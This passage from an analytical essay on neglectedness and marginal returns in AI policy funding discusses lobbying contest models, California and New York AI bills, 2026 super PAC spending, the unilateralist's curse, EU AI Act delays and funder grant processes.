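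That changes if the larger side's advantage is more than proportional. Squaring both efforts in the formula cuts the chance of winning with $1m against $10m to 1%, and produces the same S-shaped curve as the earlier example of a young field, with the opponents' spending in place of K. It also changes if a bill has to win several separate contests. With three contests that each follow the simple formula, the chance of winning all of them is the cube of the chance of winning one.

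The next table shows the chance of success against $10m of opposition. The figures in brackets are the percentage points that another $1m would add at that rate.

| Own effort | Simple formula | Squared efforts | Three contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 9% (8.3) | 1% (2.0) | 0.1% (0.2) |
| $5m | 33% (4.4) | 20% (6.4) | 4% (1.5) |
| $10m | 50% (2.5) | 50% (5.0) | 13% (1.9) |
| $20m | 67% (1.1) | 80% (1.6) | 30% (1.5) |

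With three contests, an extra dollar achieves seven to nine times as much at $5m to $20m as it does at $1m. This is an extreme case because it assumes that the three results are independent, whereas a wave of public concern would help a bill at every stage. Even if the results are linked, supporters must win all three contests, and opponents can block the bill by winning one. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that a federal AI law must get through the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, which makes it easier to block than to pass.

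Efforts of any size are also wasted if opponents respond in proportion. If opponents spend $4 for every $1 from supporters, the simple formula gives supporters a 20% chance of winning whether they spend $1m or $50m. An obscure proposal that nobody has organised against is much cheaper to win. If supporters spend $500,000 and opponents spend $100,000, supporters have an 83% chance. A donor looking for neglected policy work should therefore count the opponents' resources as well as the supporters'.

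### Whether the usual method misses institutional change

In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, the philosopher Antonin Broi argues that effective altruists could overlook a good campaign of this kind. He defines systemic interventions as those whose marginal returns increase over some large range of spending. Donors who always fund whatever does the most good at the margin can pass over such interventions, just as they can pass over the empty field in the earlier example. Broi adds that this habit gives them no reason to save for a reform that needs more money than they have now.

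In Broi's example, two donors can each support direct aid or a reform that requires both of them. The reform does 2 units of good if both support it and none otherwise. Aid does 1 unit if both give to it and 0.6 if only one does. If the first donor gives to aid, the second does better by giving to aid too, because backing the reform alone would lower the total from 1 to 0.6. Both can therefore end up giving to aid and doing half the good they could have done. Broi blames methods of assessment that assume diminishing returns and so keep the donors from seeing the reform's value. He thinks donors who knew its value would talk to each other and agree to fund it, even while thinking as individuals.

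Broi accepts that a threshold alone doesn't produce increasing expected returns, because people seldom know where it lies. One more donation to a well-funded presidential campaign raises the chance of victory slightly, with no sudden jump. His argument therefore applies best where the minimum is known to be high, or where a bill must win several contests. He identifies a possible bias in the method, but leaves open whether any systemic intervention is the best use of money.

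In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (2025), Christopher Freiman defends donors who think at the margin. He imagines hundreds of children drowning in a lake while the townspeople build a fence around it. One more builder makes no difference, because there will be enough builders without that person or too few even with them. That person could instead save several children as a lifeguard, and Freiman thinks it would be wrong to work on the fence. He says individual contributions to large political campaigns are typically like work on the fence.

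The volunteer in this story is assumed to have no chance of affecting the fence, not just a small one. In the $2m to $10m example, a $5,000 donation within that range raises the chance of passage by 1 in 1,600. Freiman uses $5,000 as the cost of saving a life through a malaria charity, so the campaign is the better choice if the law would save more than 1,600 lives, even though the donation will almost certainly change nothing. Freiman accepts that political reform can sometimes be the best use of a person's money, so he would have no objection to this.

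For donors who doubt that others will give, he suggests conditional pledges with a bonus. If pledges of, say, $5,000 each fall short of a $10m target, each donor gets their money back plus $200. This works well when somebody knows that $10m is enough. Otherwise, the organiser has to choose between a low target that may not pass the law and a high one that donors may not reach. In the example, $6m would give only a 50% chance of passage. A public target also lets opponents see how much they need to raise.

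### What research on lobbying has found

The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). About 60% of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

The contest model could explain this finding even if money matters in politics. If the two sides always raise equal amounts, each wins half the time, whether they spend $1m or $50m. Spending then doesn't predict the outcome, even though either side would lose if it stopped spending. Existing policy also reflects earlier struggles, so wealthy groups may already have much of what they want and need only defend it. The finding is a reason not to expect a bigger budget to win by itself, but it doesn't measure what an extra million would do for one side if the other side's spending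 stayed the same.

The successful campaigns in the study tended to bring large changes, as one would expect if policy has thresholds. Baumgartner and Bryan Jones had described a similar pattern over longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In their account, policy on a subject can stay much the same for decades while a small circle of specialists controls it, then change within a few years once outsiders get involved. Such specialists protected American nuclear power until critics brought it before new committees, regulators and courts. Baumgartner and Jones later found the same pattern in federal budgets. Most programmes' budgets change only slightly in most years, a few change enormously, and medium-sized changes are rarer than a bell curve would predict.

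If thresholds fall suddenly, the timing of effort matters as much as the amount. Suppose a law needs $50m of effort in an ordinary year but only $5m in a year of intense public concern, and each year has a 10% chance of being a year of intense concern. A group that spends $1m every year never reaches either figure. A group with $5m in reserve has a 65% chance of at least one opportunity to use it within ten years. This partly supports Broi's point about saving up, but a group can't save up trained staff and trusted relationships the way it saves money, so it has to keep spending something in quiet years to be ready.

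### From a veto to state laws

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was California's first attempt to regulate the most advanced AI models. It covered models that cost more than $100m to train and would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it targeted the largest models without considering whether people used them in risky settings. By then, spending another million dollars on persuading legislators would have gained nothing, because the bill had already passed and needed only the governor's approval.

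Newsom asked a group of experts what a law should contain. In their June 2025 report, they favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener built these ideas into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

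SB 53 also met less resistance than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it, after giving SB 1047 only guarded support. In the simple contest model, supporters who spend $5m have a 33% chance of winning against $10m of opposition spending and a 50% chance against $5m. A concession that halves opposition spending therefore helps as much as doubling the supporters' budget.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30m to $3m. California's law seems to have influenced the final terms in New York more than it influenced the legislature's decision to act.

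The veto probably helped SB 53, since it led directly to the expert report and showed Wiener what the governor would not accept. But AI systems also became more capable over the next year, which could have made any bill easier to pass. A bill as modest as SB 53 might have become law in 2024 if Wiener had started with it, in which case the failed bill delayed California's law by a year.

A donor deciding whether to back an ambitious bill should consider what might follow if it fails. Suppose the bill is worth 100 units and has a 20% chance of passing. If it fails, the attempt raises the chance of a later, weaker law worth 40 units from 30% to 60%. A failure is therefore worth 12 units, and since the chance of failure is 80%, the bill's expected value rises from 20 to 29.6. If failure instead hardens the opposition, the expected value falls below 20.

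One law that followed a failed bill doesn't show which effect is more common, because people rarely trace failed bills that led to nothing. Researchers could check, in every state that has considered such a bill, whether an earlier failure there made a later law more likely. They could also check the drafts of Illinois's SB 315, another state measure in this area, for passages taken from California's or New York's laws. Copied text would show that those laws had made drafting easier, but not that Illinois needed SB 1047 to fail first.

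### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

In the November 2026 elections, two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. By its own figures, it spent more than $63m, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules that override state laws. It spent at least $54m, and NDTV Profit reports that 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided.

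The win rates of Leading the Future (85%) and Public First (59%) are weak evidence of their influence, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5m went to candidates who lost.

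Shortly before the general election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI networks had put $50.7m into the primaries and then cut back sharply on congressional races. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10m on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

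The two networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Public First spent about $15m supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent about $8m against him. Counting only this money, the simple contest model gives Bores a 65% chance, but he lost. One result can't refute a 65% forecast, and many other things influenced the race. The loss may also have hurt Public First's policy goals less than it appeared to, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too. The victory cost Leading the Future a planned $25m donation, which Brockman dropped after OpenAI employees objected.

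In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8m supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that crypto and AI committees had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races with a result by the morning after the vote. Across those 12 races, they had spent $74.7m on the losing side and $28.3m on the winning side.

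These losses don't show that the money had no effect. Voters moved strongly towards the Democrats, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* describes industry money as too weak to offset this. A candidate who gains two points from advertising still loses if the national mood moves eight points the other way. Donors also tend to give to allies who are in trouble, so heavy spending is correlated with defeat even if the spending helps. The Republican-aligned Senate Leadership Fund spent far more, over $558m, and also lost its five most expensive races, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

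Money probably goes further in primaries, where fewer people vote and all the candidates belong to the same party. A Public First committee spent more than $1.6m on Valerie Foushee, a House member from North Carolina who narrowly won her primary. The spending could have decided a race that close, though nobody can tell from a single race whether it did.

Winning a seat does not ensure that a law passes. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Suppose the number of other senators who would support a bill is equally likely to be any number from 50 to 64. One more supporter is decisive only if there are exactly 59 others, a chance of 1 in 15. If $10m raises a friendly candidate's chance of winning by five percentage points, it raises the bill's chance of passing the Senate by a third of a percentage point. At that rate, Public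 First's entire $63m would buy about two points. If the range were 40 to 54 instead, it would buy nothing. Persuading sitting senators may well be cheaper than electing new ones.

The crypto industry has already run into this threshold. It spent nearly $200m on the midterms, according to IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'*, but the bill it wanted most, the CLARITY Act, stalled in September short of the 60 votes it needed. Part of the reason was concern about Trump's own crypto investments, which campaign money could do little to ease.

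Opponents of AI regulation need only 41 senators to block a bill, so Leading the Future's donations in safe seats could help them if the money buys access to lawmakers. But access doesn't guarantee agreement. The group spent over $2m on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Public opinion may have lowered the threshold more than either network did. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The poll followed a year of disputes over data centres and a series of cyberattacks using AI. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than they fear pro-AI spending. If he is right, advocates with a workable bill ready could achieve much more per dollar in 2027 than they did in 2026.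 Scott Wiener, who has written both a bill that failed and one that passed, will join the House after winning his seat with Public First's support.

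## How early work in AI policy can do harm

A failed bill that hardens the opposition leaves its supporters worse off than if they had never tried. Their work then has negative marginal value, which people who rank problems by neglectedness usually don't consider. A model with logarithmic returns excludes this possibility, because total returns rise with every extra dollar. The 80,000 Hours scoring tables also have no score for a field where more effort makes the problem worse, because the scores are logarithmic and negative numbers have no logarithm.

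The formula behind those tables can take negative numbers, but they complicate the rule because dividing by R magnifies mistakes in a neglected field as much as successes. A $100,000 grant adds 10% to the resources of a $1m field and 0.1% to those of a $100m field. If each extra 1% does one unit of harm, the grant does 10 units of harm in the small field and 0.1 in the large one.

Early policy work can do harm as well as good. The first group to brief a legislator on a subject supplies the definitions and examples, and there may be nobody else in the room who knows enough to correct mistakes in them. Groups that come much later have less influence, whether helpful or harmful.

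Larger effects in both directions aren't in themselves a reason to stay out. A project with a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 10 units of harm has an expected value of 4. Multiplying both outcomes by ten raises that to 40. With these probabilities, the expected value turns negative only if the possible harm grows by a larger factor than the possible good. If the harm is 30 units instead of 10, for example, the expected value is −2. More generally, if a success does g units of good and a failure does h units of harm, entering is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below g/(g + h). That limit is 50% when g and h are equal and 25% when h is three times as large as g.

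### How the damage happens

A rule can stay in place after the understanding behind it is out of date, a problem called lock-in. Companies build their compliance work around the rule, other legislatures copy it, and everyone who has adapted to it has a reason to resist changes. An early, modest law may also make later ones weaker. SB 53 may have had this effect on New York's RAISE Act, though New York's governor might have weakened that bill anyway.

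Early advocates can also tie an issue to one party or movement. Suppose 60% of senators in each party would support a testing law, which gives it exactly the 60 votes it needs in an evenly divided Senate. A campaign then makes the law look like a Democratic cause, and support rises to 80% among Democrats but falls to 30% among Republicans. The law gains ten Democratic votes but loses fifteen Republican ones, so it fails with 55.

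A small field can easily lose credibility because officials know it through so few people. If a committee has heard from two groups and one of them made an alarming forecast that proved wrong, the other will have trouble getting the committee to listen. The same mistake would matter much less if the committee had heard from fifty groups.

Advocacy may also alert opponents who weren't paying attention. In the simple contest model, the obscure proposal with $500,000 behind it has an 83% chance of success, which falls to 9% if an industry notices and spends $5m against it. The industry's lobbyists would still be there for the next bill.

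Finally, weak proposals can crowd out strong ones. Suppose a committee has time to study ten proposals a year and receives ten, five of them strong. If new groups send it forty more weak ones, and its staff can't tell strong from weak in advance, it will study an average of one strong proposal a year instead of five. A weak law can do similar damage by satisfying the public's demand for action without reducing the risk.

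### The unilateralist's curse

Some harmful projects go ahead even though most of the people who could have started them judged them correctly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses a situation in which several agents, all wanting the common good, could each launch an initiative alone. Each acts if its own estimate of the initiative's value is positive. Because the estimates contain errors, whether the initiative goes ahead depends on the most optimistic agent. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so, thinking a few would do little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

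If each of N groups has a probability p of misjudging a harmful project as good, and their errors are independent, then

chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five groups each have a 10% chance of error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten groups it is 65%. If the five groups all rely on the same adviser and always make the same mistake, the chance is 10%.

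This version of the curse is weakest in an empty field, because few groups can act, and it gets stronger as the field grows. A lone entrant has a 10% chance of making the mistake, but it has few knowledgeable people to consult, and its mistake may be harder to correct.

Groups can reduce the risk by agreeing on who decides, but every method has a drawback. The next table is for five groups, each assumed to have a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and the same chance of the reverse.

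| Who decides | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group can act | 41% | almost 100% |
| One chosen group | 10% | 90% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Any one group can block | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority vote does well at both preventing harm and allowing good projects. A veto prevents nearly all the harm but also stops two in five good projects, because one member's mistaken objection is enough to block them. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

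"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests several remedies for the risk that the group that most overestimates a project's value will go ahead with it alone. Groups can share their evidence, vote, or defer to an existing institution. When American microbiologists worried about combining DNA from different organisms in 1974, for example, they held off until a conference agreed on guidelines in early 1975. A group that can't contact the others can imagine how they would vote, or can demand a better estimate before it acts. In one version of the paper's model, the true values of projects and the errors in judging them both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two agents then do best if each acts only when its estimate exceeds 0.54, and four do best if each waits for an estimate above 1.

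*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* replies that the curse doesn't afflict all agents, because rational ones would allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues agree about ideally rational agents but doubt that people can do the calculation in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a more serious objection, pointing to the original paper's concession that history may not support the advice to conform. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret records of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successes better than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

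The unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible actions, so much depends on whether policy groups can undo what they do. A group can withdraw a draft bill within a day, but opponents will still remember the proposal.

### Europe's high-risk rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation took effect six days before that date and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027. The regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

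According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates were set partly so that companies would have the necessary standards and guidelines before they had to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* says that businesses had worried about the original date because there were too few standards and guidelines. This is good evidence that legislators set a deadline the supporting work could not meet.

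The delay is much weaker evidence that the Act itself did harm. The people its duties would protect must wait sixteen months longer, but without the Act they would have had no date at all. Companies that prepared early paid sooner than necessary, though many will need the same preparations in 2027. The deadline may also have pushed the standards bodies to work faster. It is unclear whether a law drafted in 2024 would have been better, because its drafters would have known more about chatbots but faced a larger industry with more to lose.

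Defenders of early action can point out that the change took only a little over eight months. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, and legislators separated it from a wider package to beat the August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The change also added prohibitions covering certain sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. But legislators may have found it unusually easy to agree on a delay that industry wanted. A proposal to tighten the high-risk duties would probably have taken longer.

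### Computing-power thresholds

Early rules for advanced AI often identify the most capable models by how much computation went into training them. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. Regulators like this measure because companies can estimate it before a model is finished, when nobody can yet test what the model can do.

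The measure began to go out of date almost immediately. In September 2024, six weeks after the AI Act entered into force, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that gets better results by doing more computation while it answers. A threshold on training computation excludes this. Training methods also improve. If they halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train when a law passed could be matched three years later with about 1.25 × 10^24, far below the limit. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more models with unremarkable abilities exceed it.

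These defects are well established, but it is unclear whether they have caused harm. Showing harm would require finding a dangerous model that escaped oversight because it fell below a threshold, or showing that companies had trained models differently to stay under one. The laws also allow for correction. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California's technology department must recommend updates to its legislature. The US federal threshold lasted only until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the whole order that contained it.

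### Attempts to override state laws

Pre-emption is the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December, Congress left a similar measure out of its annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

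State activity clearly helped provoke the order. The White House justified it partly by pointing to more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, and the order criticised a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. This supports the general worry about backlash and crowding a topic with proposals.

It is harder to blame AI safety advocates for the federal push to override state AI laws. Many of the state bills dealt with matters such as deepfakes and hiring, not catastrophic risk. The House voted before New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and before California passed SB 53, so neither law could have provoked that first attempt. The fight over SB 1047 might have contributed. AI companies also have a commercial reason to prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, whatever safety groups do.

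The Senate vote is also evidence against the idea that state laws had already made the issue partisan. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the moratorium, so the early laws had created supporters as well as opponents. The later rise of Leading the Future shows that opposition to such laws persisted.

A group considering a state bill should still count the risk of provoking a federal law that removes existing protections. A bill that would do 20 units of good has an expected value of 15 if it adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a federal law that wipes out 100 units of existing protections. If it adds 25 points, its expected value is −5. Provoking the federal law might be an advantage if that law would itself contain strong rules.

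### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $30m for OpenAI over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that mostly did research to make AI more capable. It had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing this larger partnership. The $10m a year roughly equalled 80,000 Hours' estimate of all donations to AI safety in 2017.

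In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its grant to come from a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from what the money would buy. The funder thought that if powerful AI came within twenty years, a leading developer would matter far more than a group working only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

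Critics mainly worry that the grant to OpenAI sped up AI development. In an early critique, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that OpenAI had given DeepMind a credible competitor, which made DeepMind more dangerous too, and that sharing results would help less careful developers. But OpenAI had existed since 2015, before the grant, so the grant can be responsible for only part of any harm caused by the company's existence.

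How much the grant contributed depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. OpenAI (2024) says that its nonprofit raised less than $45m from Elon Musk and more than $90m from other donors, which would make the full $30m grant a little over a fifth of the total. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that OpenAI had "an extremely short runway of cash" and missed its $100m fundraising goal in 2018 by about half. This shortage makes it more plausible that the grant mattered. But other donors might have replaced the money, or OpenAI might have turned to commercial investors earlier, which could have sped up its work.

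The size of the grant, the board seat and the reasons for both are documented. The acceleration is conjecture, and so is most of the benefit, because board discussions are largely confidential. Open Philanthropy planned to review each year, and more fully after three years, whether its involvement was making OpenAI a more positive force. Publishing specific decisions that the board seat changed would do more to settle the argument than further estimates of the $30m's effect.

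The grant also shows why independent judgement is difficult in a small field. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and consulted other AI labs and safety groups before it decided. But when few people know a subject, a funder will struggle to find advisers whose errors are unrelated to its own.

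### How one funder changed its process for disputed grants

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process, tried in 2026 to get a second opinion before acting. The fund lets several recommenders each back the projects they like best, so one recommender's support can be enough to get a project funded. SFC can decline to facilitate a grant if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit.

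SFC asked a panel of outside organisations to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 proposals whose effects were in dispute. SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) names four of the nine members, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI. The panel's opinions don't bind SFC. SFC typically shows recommenders the number of positive and negative opinions but keeps each organisation's answers confidential so that members can speak freely.

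Early messages about the new process wrongly described the panel as a body that could vote to approve or veto grants, an error for which SFC's chief executive took responsibility. Whether a single reviewer can block a grant makes a large difference. If each of nine reviewers had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a good project and could block it alone, the panel would stop 61% of good projects, compared with about 0.1% if blocking took a majority.

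SFC declined to facilitate some grants that evaluators had recommended. Manifund reports that it also doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI. A recommender in the same round, writing in *SFF is very suboptimal*, complained that confusing eligibility policies, meant to avoid funding many "advocacy" projects, wasted evaluators' time, left groups uncertain and could make the fund miss good opportunities. A ban on inflammatory work would guard against backlash and polarisation, but evaluators may disagree about which campaigns will inflame people, and a campaign that nobody finds provocative may not change anything.

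The panel is an imperfect test of harm. Its members work on the same subjects as the applicants, so they have useful knowledge, but they may also compete with the applicants for money or make the same mistakes as the evaluators. A project that SFC refuses can also still go ahead if another funder supports it. SFF expects SFC to consult the panel more often if AI-related chaos increases, because more grants would then carry serious risks.

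### The case for entering anyway

Those who favour early entry reply that staying out doesn't keep a field empty. The Commission would probably have written an AI law whether or not any safety group advised it. If a rule is coming anyway, an adviser only changes it slightly. Suppose the rule has a 30% chance of being good without the adviser and a 40% chance with the adviser. If it then turns out badly, the adviser probably didn't cause that. An entrant is responsible for lock-in mainly when entry brings about a rule that nobody else would have passed, or makes the rule worse.

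They also argue that a mistaken law does harm only until somebody fixes it. If a bad rule does 10 units of harm a year and legislators correct it after two years, the total harm is 20 units. Going without a good rule worth 8 units a year for five years forgoes 40. Drafters can make correction easier by letting regulators update technical limits, or by having a law expire unless legislators renew it. Early work also produces information about what is feasible. This reply is persuasive for thresholds and deadlines, which the EU and American cases show governments can change. It is less persuasive about party loyalty and lost trust, which legislators cannot undo by changing the law.

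Technical research can also do harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer, came partly out of alignment research. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. In the earlier square-root model of alignment progress, losing one month out of four years reduces progress by about 2%, as much as losing 4% of researchers. A donor who subtracts possible harm from the estimated value of policy work has to do the same for research that makes AI systems more useful.

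### When delay would be better

Suppose a proposal has a 60% chance of being sound and a 40% chance of being flawed. Passing it now does 100 units of good if it is sound and 100 units of harm if it is flawed. Waiting a year reduces the good a sound law does to 80 units. Whether waiting is better depends on what happens during that year.

| Situation | Expected value of acting now | Expected value of waiting |
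|---|---|---|
| A year of study shows whether the proposal is flawed | 20 | 48 |
| The year reveals nothing, and the law passes anyway | 20 | 8 |
| A year of study would help, but legislators would repeal a flawed law after 20 units of harm | 52 | 48 |
| A year of study would help, but others have a 50% chance of passing a bad rule first | 20 | 4 |

In the last row, the rival rule does 40 units of harm and ends the opportunity. Acting now would have prevented this. Waiting is better only in the first row, where it brings useful knowledge, mistakes are hard to reverse, and nobody else is about to act. A group that recommends waiting should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn and by when. It can spend the year testing drafts and talking privately to officials in both parties.

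Researchers could look for signs of harm by comparing legislatures that passed AI laws at different times. They could check whether early laws needed more corrective amendments than later ones, and whether the later ones were stricter or merely copied the early text. To help test for polarisation, they could compare how each party voted before and after national groups campaigned in a state, and check that votes did not change in the same way in similar states without campaigns. Opponents' fundraising letters and planning documents could show which bills prompted them to organise.

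SFC's disputed grants offer a smaller test. SFC has the panel's opinions on 30 to 35 proposals, recorded before anyone knew the results. In three years, reviewers who haven't seen those opinions could judge what each project did, including those funded elsewhere. If the projects that worried the panel had mostly caused harm, other funders would have a reason to wait when a similar panel objects. If they had mostly done well, the panel's caution would have been the bigger mistake.

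## Rules proposed in place of neglectedness

A reviewer judging a single disputed proposal doesn't need to know how many people work in its field, and neither does a donor who can estimate what the next dollar will achieve. Several critics think donors should make that estimate whenever they can and use neglectedness only when they can't.

### Estimating the next dollar directly

The procedure is to pick a specific use for the money, estimate what it would achieve, and divide by the cost. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate, did this to compare health spending in rich and poor countries. Britain's National Health Service would pay up to £20,000 (about $25,000 at the time) for one extra year of healthy life. GiveWell estimated that mosquito nets could save a child's life for about $7,500. At the NHS rate, the same amount would buy about four months of healthy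 life in Britain. Low spending may explain why the nets achieve so much per dollar, but the comparison doesn't depend on that explanation.

Sometimes a rough threshold is enough to compare two uses of money. The economist Lant Pritchett compared economic research with a programme of direct help for very poor families that returned about $1,720 for every $1,000 spent. He put the cost of all the world's economists over fifty years at $300bn, and the gain from China's change of economic strategy at $14 trillion. On these figures, research had the higher return if economists raised the chance of that change by at least about 4 percentage points. But this is an average over the whole profession, and one more economist might add far less.

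Côté and Steuwer note that when an evaluator has only past results, the latest change in benefits divided by the latest change in costs is a better guide than the overall average. If a programme helped 400 more people after its budget grew by $2m, the next $1m should help about 200. This rule fails when benefits rise suddenly rather than steadily. A water treatment plant does nothing until it is built, but engineers know the building cost and can allow for it. Nobody knows in advance how much campaigning it will take to end an oppressive custom, so a low ratio is weak evidence against such a campaign.

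Direct estimates therefore require data on outcomes and a judgement about whether past results will continue. Some people find it easier to estimate importance, tractability and neglectedness separately, because they feel able to guess what doubling the AI safety budget would do but not what $1,000 would do. If that budget is $100m, however, a guess that doubling it would solve 2% of the problem is also a guess about what another $100m would achieve. Splitting the estimate into factors may make it easier to check, but it adds no information about what the next dollar would achieve.

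### How much more a donor cares than others do

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed measuring neglect by how much society values an outcome instead of by the resources spent on it. In notes that 80,000 Hours published, he derived the rule mentioned earlier, that someone who cares K times as much about an outcome as society does should get roughly K times the usual return, other things equal.

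Suppose society values freeing ten hens from cages as much as a certain basket of ordinary goods, while a donor values freeing one hen as much as that basket. K is then 10. If society spends on each outcome until a dollar buys equal value by its own standards, the basket costs the same as freeing ten hens, say $20. For $20, the donor can buy one basket or free ten hens, which is worth ten baskets to the donor.

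This reasoning still works when other funders are well informed. In the earlier example of two causes with weights 10 and 1, informed funders gave 10 units of money to the first and 1 unit to the second, and the next unit then did the same good in either. A newcomer who cares three times as much about the larger cause gets 3 units of good from giving the next unit there and 1 from giving it to the smaller cause. Under the 1/R rule, that person would have chosen the smaller cause.

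*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* derives a more general result from the informed-funders model. An analyst estimates how much less money each cause gets because other people value its results less, then ranks causes by this predicted neglect instead of their actual neglect. If the difference in values is unrelated to any merit the analyst has missed, predicted neglect is as good a guide to marginal value as actual neglect would be if funders gave at random.

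Christiano's model assumes diminishing returns, but the argument also works without them if society compares whole projects. Suppose society funds every project that does at least 1 unit of good per $1m by its own standards, and so turns down a $50m project worth 49 units. A donor with a K of 10 values that project at 490 units, or 9.8 per $1m, even if it achieves nothing until it is fully funded. But the donor needs the whole $50m, so K is less useful to someone with $1m.

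The result also holds only for opportunities that society almost funds. If society thinks a project does 0.05 units of good per $1m, a donor who cares ten times as much gets only 0.5, half as much as from an ordinary grant. The right comparison is with the marginal funder, the person who cares least about the cause but still thinks it worth funding. If the least committed donors to hen charities care five times as much as the average person, a donor who cares ten times as much as the average person has a K of 2.

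Estimating K means working out what society would pay. Christiano suggests looking at simple cases, such as a disaster that would destroy $1bn of property and kill a thousand people. If society pays $5m to save a life elsewhere, it should be willing to pay $6bn to prevent the disaster. A donor who thinks the disaster would also do $54bn of harm to future generations would value preventing it at $60bn, which gives a K of 10.

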